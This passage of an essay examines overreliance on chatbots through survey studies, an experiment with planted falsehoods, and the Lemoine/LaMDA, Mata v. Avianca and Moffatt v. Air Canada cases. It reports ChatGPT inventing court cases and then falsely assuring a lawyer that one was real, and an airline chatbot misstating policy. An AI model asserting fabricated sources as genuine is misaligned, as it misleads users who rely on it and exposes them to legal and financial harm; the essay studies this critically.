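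In the Ryser study, 38% said they always checked ChatGPT's answers, 51% sometimes and 11% never. In the American survey by Warren and colleagues, only 1.4% said they always checked. The countries and the questions differed, but actual behaviour is unlikely to have differed so much. Ryser and colleagues noticed that some people who claimed to check everything also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, a 2025 questionnaire study, had a related problem. It used three items to measure caution about hallucinations, and people's answers to them did not agree well with one another. Someone who looks up important facts elsewhere may take no other precautions.

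Watching people work avoids some of these problems. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's answers and recorded what participants did during a quiz, an article summary and a travel-planning task. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), some of the 77 participants relied heavily on the chatbot. They copied whole paragraphs, didn't read the task properly and accepted false statements even after hesitating over them. Someone who hesitated in this way could truthfully report doubts in a questionnaire.

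### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Case reports can show in detail what a person believed and why, but they are a biased sample because chatbot answers that turn out to be fine rarely lead to court cases or news stories.

Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, began testing the unreleased chatbot for discriminatory and hateful language in late 2021. He thought it had feelings, including a fear of being switched off. In June 2022 he made his claims public and published an edited transcript of the conversations. Google put him on leave, then dismissed him in July.

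Secrecy towards outsiders can't explain this case, since Lemoine worked at Google and could talk to the people who built LaMDA. Google had also published a paper that January disclosing that about half of LaMDA's pretraining data was dialogue from public forums. That suggests LaMDA's first-person talk about hopes and fears had an ordinary source.

He could have tested his belief by asking the opposite leading questions. When a Washington Post reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine replied that she had treated it like a robot, so it had given her the robot she wanted. By then hardly any answer from LaMDA could have counted against his view. Its unexplained workings played some part in this, because nobody at Google could trace a particular sentence about fear to its cause and show him that no feeling lay behind it. That only left open whether LaMDA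 had feelings, and Lemoine decided that it did because of the conversation itself. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told the Post.

This is the clearest example of the ELIZA effect among the three cases. Still, Google said hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and it knew of nobody else making claims like Lemoine's. His expectations must have mattered too, since a human-like manner was evidently not enough on its own.

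*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of mental health harms linked to chatbots, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. About a third of the users had a history of mental illness, and 45% of cases involved a suspected first episode of a new illness. The collection includes only accounts of harm, so it can't show how common such harms are or how many of these users would have become ill anyway.

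### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases that supported Mata, and it invented several. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief, and they filed it in March 2023.

Schwartz believed ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine. He looked for one of the cases, *Varghese*, in a legal database and couldn't find it, but assumed it was unpublished or hard to obtain. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the court. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that it was. When Judge Kevin Castel demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written, and he called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish".

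The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023, and ordered them to write to Mata and to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. The judge penalized them largely because they stood by the cases after the court and Avianca had questioned them.

Most of the harm came from inadequate checking. A searchable copy of ChatGPT's training data would probably not have helped Schwartz, because he had already failed to find the case in a far more suitable place and had explained the failure away. He also did not need to know how the model produced the citation in order to check it. The chatbot's conversational manner more plausibly contributed, since he questioned it about its honesty as he might have questioned a colleague. But he thought it was a search engine, so his mistake also fits people's older habit of believing computers.

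Invented court cases have become a standard example of hallucination, and *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) lists them alongside misleading medical content. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in France, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that cite invented cases, which had passed 500 entries by November 2025. Many of the people involved had no lawyer. The database can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody counts the filings with real citations or those with fakes that nobody noticed. The number of entries could also grow simply because more people use chatbots and more judges know what to look for.

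### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did so, and Air Canada refused, because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer included a link to the page that explained this policy.

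Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, and the tribunal remarked that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not.

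He could have discovered the mistake and avoided the loss by opening the link. He relied too much on the chatbot, but his trust was reasonable, and better grounded than Lemoine's or Schwartz's, because he was asking an airline about its own fares on its own website. He did not need secret data or an explanation of the chatbot's workings to find the correct rule, and nothing in the decision suggests that he mistook the chatbot for a person.

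The case is also weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT was released, so it may have chosen from replies that an employee had written. The case is mainly relevant to the responsibility gap. Nobody had personally told Moffatt that he could apply later, but the tribunal still held Air Canada, which had put the chatbot on its website, responsible for the statement.
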